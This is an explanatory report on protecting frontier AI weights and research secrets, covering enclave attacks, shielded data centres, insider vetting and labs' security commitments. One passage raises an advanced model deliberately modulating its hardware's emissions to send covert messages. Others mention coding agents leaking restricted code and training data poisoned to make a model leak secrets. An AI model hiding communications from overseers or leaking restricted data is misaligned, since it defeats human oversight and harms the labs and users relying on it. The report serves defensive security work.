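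The larger problem is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected hardware in Intel and AMD processors. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as cheap and simple for someone who can attach a small device to the computer's memory and has already compromised its operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, reports that the researchers forged a machine's report with nonsensical contents that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

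According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, which depends on the main processor. Attestation is the check a lab makes before it sends its weights, so an attacker with a forged report could trick the lab into sending its decryption key to a machine that does not protect the weights. The attacker would then not need to read the weights out of the accelerator.

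Intel and AMD responded that their products do not claim to stop attacks that require physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research did not change that position. The exclusion makes commercial sense because most customers want protection from hackers and the cloud company's remote administrators, and rely on the company to guard the building. Stopping someone who can handle the hardware would take tamper-resistant packaging and stronger memory encryption, which tends to slow the system and use more memory. The forum post adds that Intel can't fix the memory encryption with a software update. According to ksayid's technical notes, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, Nvidia's protection also does not cover attacks that involve opening a chip's package to probe its memory, partly because this destroys the hardware, but a state willing to spend $1 billion on a theft could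 afford to ruin some chips.

The SL5 draft therefore asks for tamper-resistant accelerators that control access to their own memory without relying on the main processor. They might erase their secrets when they detect an intrusion. They would also have to stop an attacker from combining approved operations in an order that leaks data, for example by accepting only approved sequences. Such chips may not be available in time. Existing ones are also hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

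### Shielding against leaked signals

A spy may learn secrets without touching the chips, through side channels such as the chips' radio emissions and power use. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and notes that independent researchers struggle to study the hardware because its designs are not public.

The SL5 draft calls for two layers of shielding. Metal or similar barriers around the secure area would block radio signals, and separate power equipment would stop anyone from learning about the calculations by measuring the electricity supply. The racks that process the most sensitive models would also sit in enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. The enclosures would help if someone brought a receiver into the building. They would also help if an advanced model deliberately varied its hardware's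 emissions to send messages, which the draft raises as a possibility.

Openings limit how well a shield works, and AI racks need large ones. The racks draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, according to Help Net Security, and those above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. Each enclosure therefore has to admit heavy power cables, and often coolant pipes, without letting signals escape. Anthropic and Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, which would fill about 14,700 cabinets at 32 per cabinet.

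The draft leaves open whether every enclosure needs the full 100 decibels. The answer could greatly affect the cost, and experts already disagree about how serious the threat is.

### Hardware a lab can trust

An attacker who tampers with equipment before delivery may not need to break in. The accelerators are an obvious target, but IAPS also warns about cables, cooling and power systems, and considers parts made in China especially risky. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026; NIST draft SP 800-239) gives particular attention to the small controllers that let administrators restart and repair servers remotely. These run independently of the server's operating system, so an attacker who compromises one may keep access even after administrators reinstall all the server's software.

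The SL5 draft would have labs inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Sampling will usually reveal a widespread fault but can easily miss a few altered machines. If an attacker had tampered with 10 machines out of 100,000, a random check of 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. The lab would have to check about a fifth of the machines to raise that to 90 per cent, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

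Buying from several suppliers helps with simpler equipment. For connections between sites, for example, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Labs have much less choice of accelerators. They also cannot use the Trusted Foundry programme, which gives the US government vetted sources of chips, unless they are working on government contracts.

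### Guarding the building

Commercial confidential computing isn't designed to stop physical attacks, so the building has to keep attackers away from the machines. The SL5 draft borrows from the rules for US facilities that handle intelligence secrets. The secure area would have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, and no wireless devices. People would enter through two interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following them in, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material was in the open, or within 15 if it was locked away.

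These rules work less well against a technician who is authorised to be there. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, and sometimes hourly. Each repair may give someone a reason to handle a machine. A lab can reduce visits by leaving broken machines switched off until a scheduled repair, but then it has to buy spare capacity.

The lab's own security chief or site manager would certify that a facility met the rules. One question in the draft is whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The concern seems justified, because the certifier would work for a company that wanted the facility open.

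Guards also can't stop an attack from the air. On 1 March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Help Net Security reports that this caused regional outages. Such an attack doesn't steal the weights, but a state may be content to deny a rival their use. Spreading computing over several sites would limit the damage but give spies more places to attack.

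### RAND's design for finished models

RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres simplifies the problem by running only models that are already trained. It divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes to control which way information moves. It also uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a design follows its rules for every input the proof covers. RAND would apply these to the most critical components and to the procedures for passing data between the parts.

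Proofs are practical only for fairly small, simple systems, so the design leaves out every feature it can. That would be very hard with a lab's ordinary software. Nevo says leading labs can have up to billions of lines of code. A proof also depends on its assumptions. It can show that a circuit's design never passes weights to the outbound link, but not that the factory built the circuit as designed.

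A March 2026 presentation by Comer, of RAND, and Young illustrates what users would give up. Their secure data centre has no networking, runs fixed software on custom equipment, and has very few people on site. It operates intermittently, for work that can wait. An intelligence agency might accept these limits to analyse documents overnight.

RAND claims that proven technologies are enough to build such centres today. This is plausible for the isolation and the one-way links, which don't depend on future accelerators. But RAND also recommends that organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so "can be built" doesn't mean that anyone has tested a finished centre. A hostile state's best team might find weaknesses the designers missed.

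Nevo wrote in an earlier essay that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against such a team. The two positions are compatible because RAND's design leaves out much of what a frontier lab does. Nevo likewise suggests starting with small pilot facilities that run models but do not pre-train them. These would test the technology and could also serve as emergency shelters for a model found after training to need this level of protection.

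### Why training and research are harder to protect

A data centre that runs one fixed model performs much the same operations every day. Its operators can approve the software once and investigate any departure from it. Requests and answers are usually small compared with the weights, and few people need to work inside.

During training, researchers constantly adjust code, bring in large amounts of data and examine the model when something goes wrong. The lab also regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, because a hardware failure can stop a long run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that existing standards do not protect these checkpoints well enough. Stopping a run to investigate a possible intrusion is expensive because the chips sit idle.

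Training does have one security advantage, since it needs no connection to customers. Research could share that advantage if a lab used its best models mainly for its own work, as the SL5 draft predicts. But researchers, human or AI, would still constantly want to try new code, so requiring the lab to test and sign every program before it can access the weights is a much heavier burden on research than on a fixed service.

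Training across several sites makes the weights even harder to protect, because the sites have to share updates to the model. A full update contains a number for every weight, so it can be as large as the model itself. A connection that could send one such update every ten minutes could also be used to steal the whole model in ten minutes. Compressing the updates would allow a slower connection, but a thief could compress the weights too.

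The SL5 draft would keep each weight enclave in a single building and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. As a speculative example, the draft suggests that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange updates this way once a day. The rule might make training across several sites impossible, according to the draft, which leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection well enough to relax it.

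This would seriously restrict some companies. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that the sites can train models together in nearly real time. A lab that cannot find enough electricity for a large run at one site may have to choose between meeting SL5 and training a larger model. Training methods that let sites work separately for longer could help, but nobody has shown that they would work for a frontier model with one exchange a day.

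### A sealed module for the weights

Another approach is to build protection around the weights themselves. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere what would most improve AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing fourth.

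Banks and other companies keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant modules that use the keys without revealing them. Model weights are much harder to protect this way because they are so large and running them takes so much computing power. A module that only stored the weights would have to release them to the accelerators, so keeping them sealed in use would mean enclosing the accelerators, their memory and the links between them. For Kimi K3, which may need 12 to 16 accelerators, the module would be at least the size of a large server, and technicians could not open it for ordinary repairs.

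RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues still treat the module as something to design and build. Nevo notes that the US government has been reluctant to share some of its anti-tamper technology, and proposes licensing or releasing more of it to chip makers. That could shorten development, though wider use would also give foreign states more chances to study the technology.

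### Two reviews of existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation and NIST both asked in 2026 whether existing standards suit AI data centres, but they looked at different kinds of facility.

| | Foundation for American Innovation, February | Guo and Tomlinson (NIST draft), July |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Training centres with one owner and one user | Training and inference, including shared centres |
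| Compared with | Common security standards, including SP 800-53 | Scientific supercomputers |
| Building and leaked signals | Identifies gaps in physical security and shielding | Leaves the building to separate work |
| Main advice | Adapt existing standards to AI hardware | Monitoring, hardware-based trust, human approval of critical actions |

The foundation concludes that the common standards suit the systems they were written for, but not AI training. Many rely on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between accelerators, often too fast to inspect. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to an established catalogue such as SP 800-53. The SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 controls both do this.

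The NIST draft is broader but less demanding. It says that confidential computing ensures data stay isolated even from a data centre's operators. That is too strong after TEE.fail, an attack that relies on physical access to the hardware, which operators often have. NIST took comments on this first draft until 25 September. It gives a lab worried about a hostile state a useful list of threats, but not a plan for building a data centre.

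The draft is also voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that earlier NIST publications became part of what regulators expect. If the draft does too, NIST's choice of what to include will affect far more data centres than SL5 does, and most of those will never need to withstand a top-priority state operation.

### What it would cost

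Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities, owned by the government and operated through partnerships with companies, would require "tens of billions in funding". The estimate does not separate the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary data centre, which can also be tens of billions. The planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, is priced at $30 billion. The extra cost of SL5 could therefore be anything from a small share of Nevo's figure to most of it.

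The SL5 draft gives no prices for its controls. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for shielding thousands of AI racks, inspecting their parts or staffing the building to this standard. A small pilot would show what some of this work costs before anyone committed to a full-scale site.

The only slowdown figures are for confidential computing. There are none for how much longer research would take on an isolated network where every program needed approval to use the weights. A lab could measure this now by having one team work under the SL5 rules for a few months while a similar team worked normally.

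## Protecting research secrets and vetting the people who know them

A lab can keep a weights file inside an isolated data centre permanently, but not a training method, because the researchers who know the method go home every evening. In a study that RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked out what protecting such knowledge would take. Many of their measures apply to people rather than machines, and the strictest would restrict whom a lab can employ.

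### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

The study describes an algorithmic insight by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard the insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies these properties to a hypothetical unpublished training method that achieves the same performance with half the compute.

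| Property | Question | The unpublished method |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would a thief have to copy? | A few sentences for the idea, many pages for the full recipe |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | The inventors, then everyone who runs or plans training |
| Medium | Where is it? | Code, design documents, chat, slides and memory |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it? | Probably not from the model's answers |
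| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | Probably, on many kinds of model |
| Shelf life | How long does it stay valuable? | Perhaps eight months |

The method exists in several forms at once, so a lab could protect the code perfectly and still lose the idea through a photograph of a whiteboard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

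The only property of research secrets that helps the lab is that each method has to stay secret for only a limited time. At the historical rate of progress, a method that halves the computing needed gives a lab a lead of about eight months, or less if rivals discover it independently. By the time that lead ends, however, the lab will usually have newer methods to protect.

### Forty-four ways to lose a secret

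Twenty experts contributed to the study, ten of them in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They judged which attacks were feasible for each level of attacker and which defences would work. The researchers turned yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, looked for gaps between attack and defence, and interviewed eight experts in more depth.

Most of the experts came from security, including three who specialised in human intelligence, and only one had expertise in AI research. The panel was therefore reasonable for judging how spies get in but weak for judging how much the defences would slow research. The ratings are also hard to check because the appendix the study cites for the full scores covers a different subject.

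The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights in 2024.

| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights | How a lab might lose the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Malware on a researcher's laptop |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | 3 | An intruder logs in and reads the team's chat |
| Weakened access system | 4 | 2 | A flaw in the code repository's login software |
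| Bypassing security | 3 | 2 | A draft paper in an unprotected folder |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | 5 | A coding assistant reveals restricted code |
| Access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | A hidden microphone in a meeting room |
| Physical entry | 7 | 9 | A stranger reads a screen at a conference |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | A break-in at the company that runs the lab's chat |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | A former employee explains the method to a rival |

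Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count six vectors as new. Four involve people: leaks by former employees, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, reading over a shoulder, and surveillance from inside a building. The others are surveillance from outside and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets. A glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal an insight, though it is of little use for stealing weights. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers who looked around for sensitive information obtained it 91 per cent of the time.

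The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. This seems to conflict with 2024 scores from RAND, which rated bribery only 1 for the two weakest grades. The ratings probably differ because the human category now includes careless talk and former employees, so an amateur with $1,000 who can't bribe a well-paid researcher could still chat with one at a party.

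### Five insight security levels

The study's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five grades of attack, as the levels for weights do. Each level includes those below it and builds on the protection for weights at the same level. A lab can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

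| Level | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test models; software that detects intrusions | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing by need to know; managed and encrypted devices; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal secrecy grades and compartments; staff screening and monitoring; no personal devices or USB drives | Noticeable |
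| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; shielded rooms; approval for foreign travel | Severe |
| ISL5 | Isolated facilities; government-style clearance; no remote work; staff confined to one compartment | Close to working in an intelligence agency |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many labs may already meet the first two levels, and compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do. The experts agreed most about ISL1 and ISL2. At ISL4 and ISL5, they disagreed mainly about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict measures would be very disruptive.

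### How compartments work

Compartmentalisation means dividing information, people and systems so that few people have access to everything. The study illustrates it with a fictional lab whose training team has a recipe that saves a lot of computing. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of training data.

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. At ISL1, the lab encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee can still open the recipe. At ISL2, Chen has to ask a manager, and the training team's leader sends a summary that answers the question without giving the full recipe.

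At ISL3, each team's work gets a codename and a list of people allowed to see it. To share the training team's work with people outside its list, someone on the list writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and monitoring software records the transfer. At ISL4, two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient if it leaks. The teams also use separate encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every server in another team's compartment still can't read the training recipe.

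At ISL5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. The request goes through an administrative office, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people carry it on a drive between unconnected networks. Chen gets much the same information as at ISL2, but probably days later.

Such delays can be worthwhile because they reduce the number of people who could leak the whole method. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 33 per cent if 400 people know it, but about 2 per cent if only 20 do. A spy would probably put more effort into each of the 20, so the real benefit would be smaller.

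Compartments also make discoveries harder, because AI researchers often make them by combining ideas from several fields. Two teams that can't see each other's results may never notice that the results fit together. Dividing staff into compartments also achieves little if the lab's AI agents can read everything, since an assistant that can search all of the lab's code may show users things they have no right to see. The researchers who broke into OpenAI in July 2026 reached its private code through one employee's coding agent.

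### What the top levels would ask of staff

At ISL4, researchers would discuss the most sensitive insights only in soundproofed rooms. They would leave their phones outside and be searched on the way out. They could work remotely only from a few approved offices. The lab would review their papers and social media posts, and require those with the most sensitive access to report relationships that someone could use to coerce them. It would also compare door records, travel, meetings and the content of messages to spot unusual behaviour.

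ISL5 would forbid staff from discussing protected insights outside approved areas, even in private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some staff might have to live on site. ISL5 would also limit access to people cleared by a single country and rule out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. A company may need government help to run such clearances, and the facilities could take years to build.

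Monitoring on this scale would produce a detailed record of employees' private lives, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find people to blackmail, so the lab would have to guard that record as carefully as its research.

### How a lab acquires an insider threat

A spy may recruit an employee through bribery, persuasion or a romantic relationship. Blackmail can begin with a small favour that seems harmless. Once the employee has done it, the recruiter explains that it was a crime and threatens to report it unless the employee does more.

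An intelligence service can plant an agent among job applicants, and remote hiring makes the agent's false identity easier to maintain. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that North Korean operatives used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at US technology companies. The case shows that a hostile state can get its people past ordinary recruitment, though it doesn't show that these operatives were after AI secrets.

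Pressure on relatives is harder to screen for, because an employee with a clean record may face it only after joining. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley raised this danger in their letter to nine AI companies (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They cite an unnamed April 2025 report as finding that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that people with family or financial ties to mainland China are especially vulnerable to intimidation.

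The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have privileged access to model weights or closely related assets, and which jobs are closed to them. They also asked about vetting and monitoring, and how many people of any nationality have such access. The answers were due on 26 May 2026, but no company appears to have published its reply.

The letter's headcount questions would miss much of the risk to research secrets, because a scientist who knows a lab's best training methods but has no access to the weights might not appear in any of the totals. The letter also cited Linwei Ding's case as evidence of Chinese espionage, four months before a judge threw out the espionage verdicts.

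### How strict vetting should be

The case for stricter vetting is that no technical measure can remove a method from someone's memory. Once a dishonest researcher has legitimately learned it, the lab depends largely on that person's restraint. Screening before access is one of the few chances to prevent the theft, and repeated checks may reveal debts, threats or grievances that arise later. A few weeks of checks on a small number of people is a modest burden if a leak could shorten the lab's lead by months.

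The case against vetting is strongest when it excludes people by nationality. Frontier AI depends heavily on people who moved to the United States. Five of the nine executives the senators wrote to were born abroad: Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. ISL5 would not necessarily exclude naturalised citizens, but many researchers join a lab years before they could become citizens.

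Nationality is also a poor guide to who is a spy, even if it is linked to risk. In a hypothetical lab with 2,000 employees, 200 are Chinese nationals. Three employees secretly work for Beijing, two of whom are Chinese nationals. A Chinese national at this lab is then 18 times as likely as anyone else to be a spy. Banning Chinese nationals would remove 198 honest people to catch two spies, and leave the third in place. A security clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, were both Americans with clearances.

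Treating researchers with suspicion also does harm. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it treated researchers with Chinese ties as suspects. US law also limits how far employers can discriminate by national origin or citizenship. Researchers who leave because of such treatment take knowledge of the lab's methods with them, perhaps to a competitor abroad. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that even the weakest attackers can exploit, so a policy that drives people out may itself cause leaks.

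Harsh rules can also discourage employees from reporting threats. If they expect to lose their jobs for reporting a threat to a parent in China, they will probably keep quiet, and the recruiter can then also threaten to reveal that they hid it. A lab would do better to apply the same vetting standard to everyone who knows its most valuable secrets, keep that group small, and promise confidential help to anyone who reports pressure. It might still have to move a threatened employee to other work, but it would know about the threat.

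There are no public figures on how many insiders stricter vetting would catch at an AI lab or how many researchers it would drive away. The case for vetting people by role is therefore much stronger than the case for banning them by nationality, since a ban's harms are more certain than its benefits.

### Discoveries that weaken encryption

AI labs now also hold undisclosed discoveries that a spy might want. On 2 December 2026, such discoveries led the NSA (2026) to tell operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency called the discoveries and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat". In a separate statement with two other US bodies, it said AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread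 threat" to encryption.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They said the US standards for post-quantum cryptography were unaffected.

The companies have not said which encryption is weaker. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report that the research shortened the time attackers would need to break two widely used elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519. Computers use such curves to agree on secret keys over an open network. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could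 with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

These discoveries fall outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, which covers ways to improve AI systems. But a method for breaking codes shares many of their properties. It may be small enough to memorise, and it could work against anyone who uses the vulnerable encryption. A thief could use it without training a frontier model, though running it might still take a great deal of computing.

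The theft could also be useful long after everyone had upgraded their encryption, because intelligence services already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. New encryption would not protect those recordings, which could include a lab's own research discussions or weights in transit.

The model that found the weakness needs protection as well as the method, because a thief who stole the model might be able to repeat the work. This is presumably one reason why OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened security around their most capable models. They are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, which might help a rival estimate how much effort the search took. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. ISL4 also calls for post-quantum encryption, because weak encryption could undermine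 the barriers between compartments.

The NSA apparently wanted tighter control over who did AI cryptography research at OpenAI and Anthropic. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* cites a Financial Times report that the agency asked that only tightly defined teams working closely with it continue, which would compartmentalise the research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) instead cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked the companies to suspend the research. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same cryptographic weaknesses.

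A smaller team gives spies fewer people to target, but stopping the research altogether could leave defenders unaware of a weakness that another country had already found. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it has its own reasons to want such methods kept secret.

Anthropic had less reason for secrecy in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because the attacks it described affected no system in use. The December weaknesses concern encryption that people rely on every day, so the companies that must replace it need some warning. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing but could not share all the details. A briefing can explain what needs replacing without describing the attack, much as Dr Chen received a summary without the recipe. But foreign codebreakers can infer from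 the warning that there is a weakness to find.

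## What labs have promised, what the law asks and how secure they are

A lab's promised level of security is the one it has publicly committed to reaching. Its legal duty is what the law requires of it, and its assessed level is what someone concluded after examining its defences. These can differ greatly. A lab may promise to keep out criminals, be legally required only to describe its precautions, and turn out to have gaps that a criminal could use.

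### What five companies have promised

Labs make most of their security promises in safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to handle severe risks from their models. Labs revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes. Anthropic's went through five versions between February and July 2026.

| Company | Version | Attackers the security should stop | What triggers stronger security |
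|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies; not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days | Nothing automatic; SL4 is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | No RAND grade named | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Varies with the model, from SL2 to SL4 | Ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to speed up or automate AI research |
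| Meta | February 2025 | None named | "High" or "critical" risk that the model would enable a catastrophe |
| xAI | August 2025 | Motivated attackers who do not work for a state | No higher level set |

Google's framework is the only one of the five that ties each kind of dangerous ability to a RAND level. It sets SL4 for a model that could automate the work of Google's AI researchers. But Google recommends these levels to all developers, and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same. Meta promises to secure its most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. None of the five companies unconditionally promises to keep out a capable state.

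Unreleased models matter here because a lab's best model may never go on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep Model 2, which is apparently more powerful than Mythos, for internal use. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's regular risk reports must cover an internal model if it could pose much greater risks than earlier ones, for instance because it does large-scale research on its own. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is that risky. These disclosure rules don't require Anthropic to protect Model 2 better than the models it sells.

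OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, and Google's also covers large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. Meta promises to restrict access to models it considers too dangerous to release. xAI's promise concerns the theft of critical information about its Grok models, so it seems to cover unreleased versions.

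### How Anthropic narrowed its promise

Anthropic has published the most detailed promises but has since narrowed them, according to its change log. In October 2024 it stopped promising that its basic security standard would protect against distillation, because the models then under that standard were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection. Anthropic says Chinese labs later distilled Claude on a large scale.

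In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers the standard had to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, whatever their skill. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought such people were more likely to trick the public model than to steal a copy, and that few employees could steal one.

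That reasoning is sound for the danger Anthropic had in mind, but weaker for espionage. A foreign intelligence service needs only one employee with the right access, and it could use the stolen model for hacking or AI research instead of weapons. The change also loosened the standard just as Anthropic had to meet it.

Anthropic made the larger retreat in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, those measures had to include protection against theft by states. The 2026 version moved this protection, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because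 if one lab paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some of Anthropic's promises still depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The obligation lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since labs rarely know how far ahead they are, the promise may never take effect.

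Anthropic (2026) replaced the old commitment with security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The main goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On that timetable, the models for which Anthropic recommends SL4 could exist months before it finishes the improvements.

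The roadmap also shows that Anthropic postponed its deadline for finishing the first phase of a study of extreme security, including isolated networks, from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to concentrate on more immediate improvements. It said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was running real workloads in it to measure how much productivity it lost. It had done little on the matching physical security, but planned to deploy some isolated systems for running models soon.

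Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a second prototype, which checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. It would help reveal whether an intruder had replaced or altered a model, but would not prevent theft.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, argues that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company will not keep, but warns that other labs could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right. The 2026 policy gives readers a more accurate picture of what Anthropic will do, but fewer firm commitments to hold it to.

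### What the law requires

No US law sets a minimum level of security for model weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law therefore makes a company's own statements legally binding, however strong or weak they are.

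A company can also choose which of its statements are legally enforceable. Anthropic covers its duties under California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a promise in its voluntary policy does not automatically become enforceable in the state.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it to read other people's email, the lab would probably not have to report the theft, even if it found out the next day.

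New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit in which specialists tried to reach the weights would be much more useful than one that only confirmed that a lab had followed its own framework, which would add little because a lab could pass by promising little.

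European law is stricter on paper. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them and their physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Developers can show compliance by signing the voluntary code of practice of July 2025. A company that signs must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It must protect the weights from development until it publishes or securely deletes them. If someone copies the weights out of its systems, the company must send an initial report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if no one was hurt.

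Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules. The code does not require signatories to promise that they will stop the best operations of the most capable states.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the largest closed models to many countries. In May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. An export control like this can discourage companies from placing copies in data centres where theft is easier, although it does not stop thieves themselves. The rule would also have given the government a record of where some copies were.

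The White House's accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed under it to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

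### The December ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

One named expert, Brianna Rosen, supported it. Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She considers SL3 itself well below what a lab needs against a state like China.

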